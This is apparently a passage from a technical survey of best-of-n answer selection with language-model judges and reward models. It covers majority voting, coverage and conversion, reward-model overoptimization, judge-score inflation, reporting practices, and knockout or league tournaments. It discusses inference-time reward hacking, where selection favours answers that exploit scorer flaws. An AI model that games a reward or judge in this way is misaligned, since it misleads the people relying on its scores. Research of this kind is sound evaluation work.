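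Using different models reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Liu had four models from different developers solve each problem independently. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 competition maths problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. A vote among these models could not detect such errors. The MMLU-Pro figure is partly due to the test's multiple-choice format, which limits the number of possible wrong answers.

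### Keeping the highest score

A reward model or a judge that gives graded scores lets the system keep the highest-scoring candidate. This uses more information than a pass or fail and often works better. Iyengar tested up to 16 attempts per programming issue and found that keeping the agent's highest-rated attempt beat every fixed pass mark whenever there was more than one attempt.

But with top-score selection, success depends less and less on the score's average accuracy as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this by ranking all the answers that a model might give to a prompt from the lowest score (u = 0) to the highest (u = 1). Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at rank u. The highest of n random ranks has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average quality of the pick is

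V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

For n = 1 this is the plain average. By n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

Suppose 20% of answers in the lower half of the scores are correct, and 60% of those in the upper half, except in the top 1%. Most answers in the top 1% contain something that wrongly raises their score, and only 10% of them are correct.

| n | Winner comes from the top 1% | Winner is correct |
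|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 2 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 4% | 56% |
| 8 | 8% | 56% |
| 16 | 15% | 53% |
| 64 | 47% | 36% |
| 256 | 92% | 14% |

Success peaks at about six candidates, and by 64 it is lower than with a single random answer. Yet the fault would barely show up in ordinary tests of the scorer. If scores carry no other information within each band, the scorer ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 70% of the time, compared with 71% without the fault.

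Gui and colleagues prove that quality can decline with n only if Q falls somewhere as the score rises. An added candidate is picked only if it scores higher than the current leader, so it lowers average quality only if answers with even higher scores tend to be worse. Inaccurate scores are therefore not enough to cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of scores that are all too high by the same amount, which still rank the candidates perfectly, so adding candidates does no harm.

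Picking the answer with the highest score also works better on some tasks than others. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an accepted answer picked at random. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than accepting or rejecting answers with a single judge call.

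### Why the highest scores can mislead

Whether the highest scores can be trusted depends on how the scorer's largest errors arise. Gui and colleagues analysed scores that are the sum of an answer's true quality, which has an upper limit, and an independent error. A very high score could then come from a good answer with a large error or a poor answer with an even larger one.

With normally distributed errors, an error of 21 is far less likely than one of 20, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good answer. The quality of the chosen answer keeps improving towards its upper limit as the number of candidates grows. If the probability of an error falls by a constant factor with each extra point, as in the Laplace distribution, scores beyond a certain level provide no further evidence of quality, and the quality of the chosen answer levels off. If very large errors are more common still,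 an error of 21 is almost as likely as one of 20, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality and the chosen answer eventually becomes no better than a random one.

Even normal errors can cause a decline if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. The highest scores then go to the answers that the scorer judges least accurately, and the chosen answer can be worse than a random pick. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, one of the scorers that failed this way ranked random pairs correctly 83% of the time.

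Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when the turn comes if answers are simply right or wrong. Let the scores of correct answers be normally distributed with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. In a large sample of size n, the highest correct score is roughly μ₁ + σ₁√(2 ln n), and the highest wrong score is roughly μ₂ + σ₂√(2 ln n). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong answers catch up when the two are equal, which gives

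n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The crossing comes at about 90 candidates if correct answers score 1.5 points higher on average, and at about 3,000 if they score 2 points higher. A modest difference between two scorers can therefore determine whether anyone sees the decline. The formula is only a rough guide, since it ignores the proportion of correct answers and uses an approximation that is poor for small sets, but it matched Yano and colleagues' simulations well.

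Success can also fall at first and rise later. Going from one candidate to two helps if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, because the second candidate matters only when exactly one of the two is correct. Whether success eventually rises or falls depends on the highest scores. The initial and eventual directions together give four possible shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) had described the same four shapes for true quality in general, not only for right and wrong answers.

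Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, reach a similar conclusion from a simpler model based on linear regression. They find a best number of samples when the judge's preferences differ enough from the true goal. The danger is greatest when worse answers get more extreme scores, the same pattern behind Yano and colleagues' formula. In tests on grade-school maths, with a Llama model answering and a Mistral model judging, the results had the predicted shape but did not match the theory exactly.

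### How soon the decline begins

Researchers saw this decline early in work on best-of-n for language models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to score solutions to grade-school maths problems and kept the highest-scoring one. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They called their scorer a verifier, but it ranked solutions instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the guarantee that success never falls did not apply.

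Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect systematically. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human raters and supplied the preferences for training smaller reward models. The researchers then selected outputs with a smaller model and measured their quality with the gold one. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the curve

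gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs differ from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n this divergence is about ln n − 1 + 1/n. The gain is greatest when d = α/(2β).

The decline is slow because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at about 147 candidates, then falls to 5% below the peak at 1,000 candidates and 19% below it at 10,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the curve for other sizes. However, they used a gold model to measure true quality, so the results would not show any faults it shared with the smaller models.

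More training data should postpone the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain over a random output can be at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of human comparisons used in training, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection cannot raise this limit and may do harm. Since K for best-of-n is roughly ln n − 1, the useful number of candidates can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows far more slowly. If p is 1, doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons.

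This theory is too pessimistic in treating a reward model as learning nothing about responses that were not in its training comparisons. But its predicted dependence on the amount of data explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

With a few dozen candidates, declines seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses contained a smaller share of correct answers than the full set. Only one of the six, with Eurus-RM-7B as the scorer, showed a clear rise and fall. Success peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With three other scorers, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, each added candidate made the result worse, with total losses of 7.6 to 17.1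 points. These reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

In another test, with 256 answers to each maths problem, none of four reward models showed a statistically clear decline in success when it scored answers in the usual way. When one of them, based on Tulu 3, scored the answers without the questions, success peaked at four candidates and fell by 6.0 points by 256. When the researchers hid the questions but kept the usual chat format, the fall was only 0.8 points and could have been due to chance. The unfamiliar format therefore seems to have caused much of the larger fall.

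Yano and colleagues suggest that declines in accuracy may be more common in larger sets. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model that answered it. Correct answers had higher average scores, but with most of the reward models, the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In their theory, this is the condition for an eventual decline, and some of their accuracy curves did turn down. Greater variation is only indirect evidence, though, because it can come from wrong answers with very low scores, which are never chosen.

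Tests with few candidates cannot rule out that results get worse with many. Suppose only the top 0.1% of scores are misleading. With 32 candidates, the winner comes from that group about 3% of the time, which is too rare for most experiments to detect. With 1,000 candidates, this happens 63% of the time.

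## What the number of candidates does to reported best-of-n results

A published best-of-n score measures a generator and a selector together. It can rise because the model writes better candidates, because the selector chooses better among them, or because the developer drew more samples. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, separate the first two influences with an identity. If the system submits one of its candidates unchanged, then

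accuracy = coverage × conversion

Coverage is the probability that at least one of the n candidates is correct. Conversion is the probability that the selector picks a correct candidate when there is one. In one example, the right answer to a multiple-choice question was J. Of eight candidates, three answered A, one answered F, one answered J and three gave no readable answer. The question counts as solved for coverage, but a majority vote returned A.

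The software that extracts the final answer from each candidate can matter as much as the generator or the selector. Ma and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy on the GPQA Diamond science questions from 5.6% to 19.2% by repairing incomplete or badly formatted candidates, without retraining either model. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so both figures probably depend more on how often the answers were readable than on the model's knowledge of science.

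### Estimating coverage

To estimate coverage, a tester draws m samples for a problem and counts the correct ones, c. The standard estimate for k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct one, so pass@2 is 50%.

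Treating c/m as the model's true success rate p and calculating 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ underestimates coverage on average. For example, if a model is right a quarter of the time, its true coverage with two attempts is 43.75%. Over many sets of four samples, this calculation averages about 39%, while the standard estimate averages 43.75%.

The same counting works for a selector that keeps the highest-scoring candidate. If no scores are equal, the probability that the candidate with the r-th highest score is selected from a random draw of n is C(m − r, n − 1) / C(m, n). Suppose the selector gives the one correct answer the second-highest score of the four.

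| n | Random pick is correct | Selector's pick is correct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 100% |

A tester has to estimate coverage for each problem before averaging, because problems differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B solved MATH competition problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have given 96% coverage. The actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

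### How coverage, voting and selection separate

The best-known data come from *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 project in which Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now old. On MATH, Llama-3-8B's coverage reached 98%, but majority voting stayed near 43%, according to Iyengar's analysis of the samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Llama-3-8B reached 100% coverage and 87% with voting. The larger Llama-3-70B also reached 100% coverage on GSM8K, and 97% with voting.

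Bay and Yearick explain that voting stops improving because, as samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. Its accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right. On the other problems, more samples make the vote worse, just as adding people to a crowd does when they share a mistake. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with its remaining answers scattered. With 100 samples, at least one is almost certain to be right, but the vote is right only about 11% of the time.

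The right answer can win a vote without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a very small Llama model to each of 500 MATH problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%. The vote's accuracy levelled off at about 64 samples, while coverage rose to 88%.

Accuracy with a trained selector can level off too. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 samples to 16 raised coverage on hard problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, but accuracy with a trained verifier stayed at about 38%, so conversion (accuracy divided by coverage) fell from 63% to 55%. The newly covered problems probably had only one or two correct answers among sixteen, which any imperfect selector would struggle to find, so the fall doesn't show that the verifier's judgement got worse.

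How far accuracy lags behind coverage depends on the selector. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) studied questions about cause and effect that have several valid answers, which can split the vote. If four valid answers each have a 15% chance of appearing and one invalid answer has a 40% chance, the invalid one wins a vote over many samples, even though 60% of them are valid. On the same sets of eight candidates, voting, a reward model and a judge model were each right about 30% of the time, while a program that checked answers against the rules of causal inference was right 42.1% of the time. The comparison favours the program, because the grading used the same rules.

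### Comparing models at different n or with different selectors

Because coverage and conversion differ between models, changing n or the selector can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt and always makes the same mistake when it fails. Model B always solves 55% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| How the system chooses its answer | Model A | Model B |
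|---|---|---|
| One sample | 40% | 55% |
| Perfect test, 2 samples | 64% | 55% |
| Perfect test, 15 samples | Over 99.9% | 55% |
| Majority vote, 15 samples | 21% | 55% |

A developer who gives model A two attempts and a perfect test to choose between them, but gives model B one attempt, will report that A is nine points better. A user who takes one answer from each will find that B is 15 points better. Even when both models get 15 attempts, A scores higher if the test chooses the answer, but B scores higher if a vote does.

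Training can produce this kind of reversal. Todd Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. On a set of olympiad problems, its accuracy with one attempt rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, but its coverage with 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. In a separate test, most of the harm was on problems that the original model solved in less than 10% of attempts but might solve at least once in 256. Training cut coverage on these by 39 points. The overall reversal is small, about the size of the variation between training runs, though all three runs ended below the original model. On an easier set of problems, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

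Differences in n can also distort comparisons between selectors. *C2* (2026) tested two reward models on one small model's answers to GPQA Diamond. C2's reward model, which uses written criteria, scored 43.9%, 46.5% and 47.5% with 4, 8 and 16 candidates. The other scored 41.4%, 43.4% and 44.4%. C2's model led by five or six of the 198 questions at every n, but with 4 candidates it scored one question lower than the other model did with 16.

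Comparing two models at equal n isn't always fairest, because one may use much more computation per answer. Llama-3-70B, for example, uses roughly eight times as much as Llama-3-8B. A user with a fixed amount of computation needs a comparison in which both models use the same total.

### Using the selecting judge's own score

Some developers report the score that the selecting judge gave the winner. Selection inflates that score, and the formula for the winner's overstatement shows that the inflation grows with n. Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect with a small model that wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and also judged them. With one program per problem, the judge passed about 47%. When the system picked a program the judge liked from the 16, the judge passed about 88% of those picked. The share of correct programs, measured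 by hidden tests, rose only from 27% to 29%.

If the judge either accepts or rejects each candidate, the winner's pass rate is the chance that the judge accepts at least one of the n candidates. That chance rises with n even if every candidate is wrong.

The bias gets worse if a system adopts a new version only when it appears to improve on the old one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a harmful change measured with a typical error as large as the harm. Such a change appears to be an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, a change that does one point of harm seems to help by about half a point on average.

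The remedy is a separate measurement whose errors are unrelated to the judge's. The tester needs to score only the winner and a random candidate for each prompt, so human labels or a more expensive test can be affordable. Running the same judge again removes only errors that vary from run to run, so a judge that overrates long answers will overrate a long winner again.

A different judge may share some of the first judge's errors. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, the winner of sixteen candidates was 0.88 better than average but appeared to be 3.53 better. Suppose a second judge is equally noisy and shares a third of the first judge's error variance. It will rate the winner 1.77 better than average, twice the true figure. The remaining overstatement grows with n, in proportion to the expected maximum.

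Judges share errors of this kind. When Chenyu Zhou had three models, two from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, judge the same wrong programs, all three accepted the same 16.4%, which is 2.4 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used two separate reward models to score best-of-8 picks and compared the picks with the average candidate. This keeps the selecting model's own chance errors from inflating the result, but a preference that all the models share would still inflate it.

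### Testing a judge on easier choices than it will face

Developers often test a judge on pairs and then use it to choose among many candidates. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 was 94% accurate on the easiest pairs and 66% accurate on the hardest. With one good candidate among sixteen, those figures would fall to 66% and 16%, if its skill stayed constant and its errors were normally distributed. A developer who tests the judge only on easy pairs and expects 94% accuracy could therefore be wrong by almost 80 points, partly because there are more candidates and partly because they are more similar.

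Benchmarks for judges and reward models reduce the first problem by using more than two candidates, but usually only a few more. The original RewardBench used pairs, while RewardBench 2 mostly uses four candidates with one correct, so guessing scores 25%. *RMGAP* (2026) also uses four and reports accuracy on pairs separately, and *Time to REFLECT* uses five to eight.

Scores on these benchmarks can overstate how accurate a selector will be when it has more candidates to choose from. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested averaged 84.1% on RewardBench 2. If its errors were normally distributed and it were equally skilled at every task, that score would correspond to about 62% with 16 candidates and 41% with 64. The benchmark covers six quite different kinds of task, so these conversions are rough.

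Judges may keep the same ranking as the number of candidates grows, even as their accuracy falls. If errors are normally distributed with the same spread for all candidates, the judge with the higher d′ is more accurate at every n. But a rare fault can reverse the order. Suppose that with four candidates, one judge is right 80% of the time and another is right 85% of the time. The first has normally distributed errors. For the second, each wrong answer has a 2% chance of containing something that makes the judge give it the top score. With 64 candidates, the first judge would be right about 35% of the time. The second would be right at most 28% of the time, because at least one wrong answer would trigger the fault in 72% of sets.

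Evidence is limited on whether real rankings hold as the number of candidates grows. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, three models stayed in the same order when the lists grew from 5 options to 160, although the gap between the best and worst widened from 11 points to 62. The two reward models in *C2* also kept their order from 4 candidates to 16.

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to test whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict best-of-16 results on seven other benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.87. This is encouraging, but the tasks changed along with n. The reward models also ranged from poor to excellent, so the correlation could be this high even if the top five were in the wrong order.

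A reward model that scores high on a general benchmark may also choose poorly when the goal is different. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used four general reward models to choose among up to 64 texts meant to match a particular person's writing. On one set of academic texts, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, from the series that led RewardBench 2, chose texts that were less similar to the reference text as n grew. Similarity fell by 0.022 on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1. If the drop grew in proportion to the expected maximum, it would have been only about 0.005 with two candidates, which a test on pairs could easily miss.

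### When a comparison is still valid

A selector that rarely finds the best of sixteen candidates can still allow a fair comparison of two models. If both models answer the same problems with the same n and the same selector, and independent labels measure the quality of the picks, the result shows which model works better with that selector in that setting.

A best-of-n comparison may not show which model writes better single answers, because selection helps more when a model's answers vary more in quality. Suppose one model's answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while another's have an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the selector's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality for both models, the second model's selected answers are better on average with four candidates (0.56 to 0.51), but the first model's are better with sixteen (0.88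 to 0.74).

If a judge adds half a point to everything one model writes, the bonus doesn't change which of that model's own candidates wins. But it can affect the reported result if candidates from different models compete in one set, if the judge's scores are what gets published, or if a candidate needs a fixed score to pass.

Iyengar found that, with a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When Iyengar instead set a separate pass mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about the number expected by chance.

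Researchers can compare selectors by giving them all the same candidates, as Vaidya and colleagues did. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the selectors, not from the quality of the answers they received, but it may not hold for other values of n.

### What a report should include

To interpret a best-of-n result, a reader needs to know n, what selected the answer (including the judge's version and prompt), and whether the selector used hidden tests or an answer key that users won't have.

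The report should also describe how the candidates were presented to the judge. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two judge models on 300 sets of four answers from RewardBench 2. Showing the answers in seven different orders and combining the results raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.0% to 91.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.3% to 89.7%. Repeating the original order didn't reliably improve accuracy. Malik and colleagues tried judge models in two formats, choosing from all four answers or rating each separately, and published each judge's better result. That makes it hard to compare judges under a single format, and picking the better of two noisy scores tends to raise the published figure slightly.

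The rule for breaking ties can change the result, as it did in Kim's tests on tables. Landesberg reports that the highest score was tied on 99% of prompts. Vaidya and colleagues decided before the evaluation that the earliest of the highest-scoring candidates would win.

A curve over several values of n is more useful than a single score. It should include the accuracy of a random pick and of a perfect selector, so that readers can see how much the selector gained and how much it missed. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* compares selectors with both. On its recommendation tasks, more candidates helped some general reward models, but the best of them captured no more than 23% of the possible gain.

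When answers are short enough for matching ones to be counted, a graph of best-of-n results should also show majority voting. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) looked at questions on which an untrained verifier and the majority vote disagreed and exactly one was right. On two sets of maths problems, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the verifier was right in only 4% to 33% of these cases. A developer who compared the verifier only with a random pick could have missed that majority voting worked better.

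The tester can calculate the whole curve from one set of m samples per problem by averaging over all subsets of each size. It helps to make m larger than the largest n on the graph, because when the two are equal, each problem has only one subset of that size, and the estimate depends heavily on which samples were drawn.

Extra samples add much less precision to a benchmark's average score. In the *Large Language Monkeys* data, Bay and Yearick found that the correctness of two attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6, because some problems are much harder than others. As a result, 10,000 attempts at each problem gave only about as much information about a model's average single-attempt accuracy as two independent observations per problem would. A tester with money left over would learn more by adding problems.

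## Procedures that limit the decline

If selection gets worse with more candidates, a developer has to identify the cause before choosing a remedy. Judging candidates in small groups can help a selector that neglects part of a long list, but it doesn't help a reward model that gives its highest scores to bad answers. Most remedies involve repeating judgements, which removes only the errors that change from one judgement to the next.

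### Small groups and knockout rounds

In a knockout, the selector compares candidates in pairs, drops the loser of each pair, and repeats with the winners until one is left. Sixteen candidates take four rounds, with 8, 4, 2 and 1 comparisons. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so n candidates take n − 1 comparisons. The selector never considers more than two candidates at a time, however many there are.

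The drawback of a knockout tournament is that the best candidate has to win every round. If the selector is right in 80% of comparisons, the best of sixteen candidates wins all four rounds with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. Deciding each match by the majority of three independent judgements raises the accuracy of each match to 89.6% and the best candidate's chance of winning the tournament to 64%, but triples the number of comparisons from 15 to 45. A round robin, which compares every pair once and picks the candidate with the most wins, takes 120 comparisons.

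The next table compares these procedures when one candidate is better than fifteen equally good rivals. It assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent across judgements.

| Procedure | Judgements | Candidates read, counting repeats | Picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen at once | 1 | 16 | 32% |
| Four groups of four, then the four winners | 5 | 20 | 37% |
| Knockout in pairs | 15 | 30 | 41% |
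| Knockout, majority of three | 45 | 90 | 64% |
| Knockout, majority of seven | 105 | 210 | 87% |
| Round robin | 120 | 240 | About 76% |

The selector is equally skilled in every row, so the table leaves out any harm a long list does to the selector's judgement. The lower rows do better only because the selector judges the best candidate afresh several times. If its impression of each candidate never changed, the candidate that impressed it most would win under every procedure, and each row would show 32%. Judge models seem closer to this case than the selector in the table is, because they often repeat their mistakes, as Lin and colleagues' test of splitting suggested.

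Comparing candidates in smaller groups helps most when a long list makes the selector choose less well. This seems likely for people who run out of time or patience, and for models that give too little weight to later options.

### People choosing in rounds

In *Designing a Sequential Choice Architecture to Reduce Choice Overload*, Besedes, Deck and colleagues (2012) tested group selection on 111 people, who chose among sixteen gambles. Each gamble paid $25 if a random card showed one of certain numbers, and nothing otherwise. The best gamble paid out about 80% of the time and the worst about 34%. Since the prize was always the same, the best choice didn't depend on a person's attitude to risk.

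Each participant used three methods, in random order. In one, they saw all sixteen gambles at once. In another, they chose from four, then repeatedly compared their favourite with three new ones until they had seen all sixteen. In the third, a tournament, they chose one gamble from each of four groups of four, then chose among the four winners.

| Method | Chose the best gamble | Average loss in the chance of winning |
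|---|---|---|
| All sixteen at once | 23% | 14 percentage points |
| Favourite against three new ones | 25% | 14 percentage points |
| Tournament | 36% | 12 percentage points |

Carrying the favourite forward also split the task into five choices among four gambles each, but it hardly helped. People tended to stay with what they had already chosen. They found a gamble they had picked in the previous round about as attractive as a new one whose chance of winning was 10 percentage points higher. In the tournament, the gambles on screen were either all new or all previous winners, so none had this advantage.

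Extra time alone probably does not explain the tournament's better results. The tournament took 90% longer than choosing from all sixteen at once, but carrying the favourite forward took 120% longer and gave almost no improvement.

Besedes and colleagues also found that people chose the best gamble available in 48% of the tournament's rounds, compared with 23% when all sixteen were on screen, and called this consistent with choice overload. That comparison is weak evidence. If the other options were equally good, someone who is right 48% of the time with four options would be right about 20% of the time with sixteen, with no loss of skill. The tournament's advantage over a single choice from all sixteen is more convincing, because people had to find the best of sixteen gambles with both methods.

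The tournament raised the share of best choices by more than half, but it raised the average chance of winning by only two percentage points, worth 50 cents on a $25 prize. It was also unpopular, with 56 participants liking it least and more than half (59) preferring to choose from all sixteen at once. Of the 30 people who did best with the tournament, only 17% preferred it. An organisation that wants its raters to use a tournament may therefore have to require it.

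### A knockout with a guarantee

In a knockout, a language model writes n candidate answers and compares them in random pairs, judging each pair K times and keeping the answer it picks more often. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that under certain conditions the chance of returning a correct answer this way approaches 100%.

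The proof makes two assumptions about the problem. The model must write a correct answer with some probability p greater than zero. It must also pick the correct answer more than half the time from any pair that contains one correct and one wrong answer. If c is its lowest accuracy on any such pair, then

failure ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ × e^(−2K(c − ½)²)

The first term is the chance that none of the candidates is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct candidate loses to a wrong one in any of its log₂ n rounds. The procedure needs at most (K + 1) × n calls to the model.

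The bound overstates the failure rate. With p = 0.3, c = 0.8 and sixteen candidates, it guarantees a failure rate below 5% only with 25 judgements per match, although the actual rate would then be below 1%. The number of judgements needed rises steeply as c approaches one half. A model that is right on 55% of pairs needs about 36 times as many as one that is right on 80%.

Chen and colleagues also showed that more candidates help even if the number of judgements per match stays the same. Suppose a share p of the candidates in one round are correct, and the judge is right on every mixed pair with probability c. The winner of a match is correct if both candidates are correct, or if one is correct and the judge picks it. The share of correct candidates in the next round is therefore

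p′ = p² + 2cp(1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and c = 0.8, the share rises from 30% to 43%, 57%, 72% and 84% over four rounds. The final 84% is much better than the 41% in the earlier example because about five of the sixteen candidates are correct, and any of them is an acceptable winner. With 64 candidates, the result is 96%.

The second assumption fails if, for example, the judge prefers the wrong answer in 60% of mixed pairs. Then c is 0.4, and by the same formula, choosing among sixteen candidates reduces the chance of a correct result from 30% to 16%. Repeating each comparison makes this worse, because a majority of three such judgements is right only 35% of the time.

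Real benchmarks contain many problems of this kind. Chen and colleagues tested a mixture of two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on the GPQA science questions. Accuracy rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. When they reran the procedure on only the questions where the first run suggested that both assumptions held, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% and then levelled off, probably because some of these questions did not meet the assumptions. Later knockout procedures by Toshniwal and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues also fell well short of perfect selection.

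The knockout usually beat a majority vote on the same candidates, but it needed five times as many calls to the model. It kept its advantage when Chen and colleagues allowed for the extra calls. With the mixture of models, a knockout among 8 candidates, which takes about 40 calls, was more accurate than a vote among 64. With Llama alone, however, the knockout did not consistently beat a vote on the same number of candidates.

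A knockout is also vulnerable to a single persistent mistake. Suppose there are sixteen candidates, and the judge always prefers one particular wrong answer to the best candidate but prefers the best candidate to all the others. If that wrong answer wins half of its other matches, it will eliminate the best candidate 27% of the time, however often the judge repeats each comparison. In a round robin, the best candidate would lose one match, win the other fourteen and almost certainly come first.

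Chen and colleagues therefore also tested a "league", which picks the candidate with the highest average win rate. With sixteen candidates, comparing each one with four or five opponents worked about as well as comparing it with all fifteen. In practice the league was about as accurate as the knockout. The league fails when the judge overrates a wrong answer against nearly every opponent, and more comparisons don't correct the error. Comparing all pairs can also require more judging without helping, as it did in Landesberg's stricter test with four candidates.

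### Shuffling and averaging

A judge that favours some positions in a list can read the candidates in several orders and average each candidate's scores. Suppose each position adds a fixed bonus to a candidate's score. If every candidate appears once in every position, they all receive the same total bonus, so position can't affect which one wins. This takes as many readings as there are candidates, which is reasonable for four but a lot of work for 160. Using only a few random orders still removes part of the bias. Seven, for example, reduce the typical leftover bonus to about 38% of its original size.

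Huang and colleagues call their version of this method PCFJudge. The judge reads four answers in each order, scores and ranks them for factual accuracy, and flags those that express uncertainty appropriately. An answer's final score combines its average score, its average rank, how often it came first and, with a small weight, how often it was flagged. The exact weights made little difference.

Raising GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.00% to 91.33% took 21 readings per question, because the researchers ran the seven-order procedure three times and averaged the results. The table gives the accuracy from a single run.

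| Readings | GPT-5.4, same order each time | GPT-5.4, different orders | Claude Sonnet 4.6, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | – | 86.3% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 88.7% | 87.7% |
| 7 | 86.0% | 89.3% | 88.0% |

Showing GPT-5.4 the candidates in three different orders worked as well as using seven, at less than half the cost. The gain came from changing the order, not from repeating the judgment.

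In a single run, averaging over seven orders of the answers reduced the judge's errors only from 42 to 32 in 300 questions. If GPT-5.4 had been right 86% of the time in each order on every question, with independent errors, a majority vote over the seven orders would have been right about 99% of the time. In most of the 32 remaining errors, the judge presumably chose the same wrong answer wherever it appeared. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not help if the errors are perfectly correlated.

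### Choosing one item at a time

Another way to reduce the effect of order is to have the model choose one item, remove it from the list and choose again. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, tested this on lists of films. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the films a user had enjoyed and had it rank 10, 20 or 30 others. They then reversed the list and measured how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings. They also checked how many of the user's three favourites from the list appeared in the model's top five.

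| Films | Consistency, one reading | Consistency, one at a time | Favourites in top five, one reading | Favourites in top five, one at a time | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 72% | 76% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 55% | 63% | 25% |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 43% | 50% | 17% |

Much of the fall in accuracy occurred because a random guess is less likely to be right in a longer list. The fall in consistency is harder to explain this way, because tau is an average over pairs and doesn't automatically fall as a list grows. Longer lists therefore seem to have made the model more sensitive to order, and choosing one film at a time largely prevented this.

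The same method made book recommendations more consistent, but they matched readers' preferences less well. With 30 books, consistency rose from 0.47 to 0.65, while the share of favourites in the top five fell from 53% to 44%.

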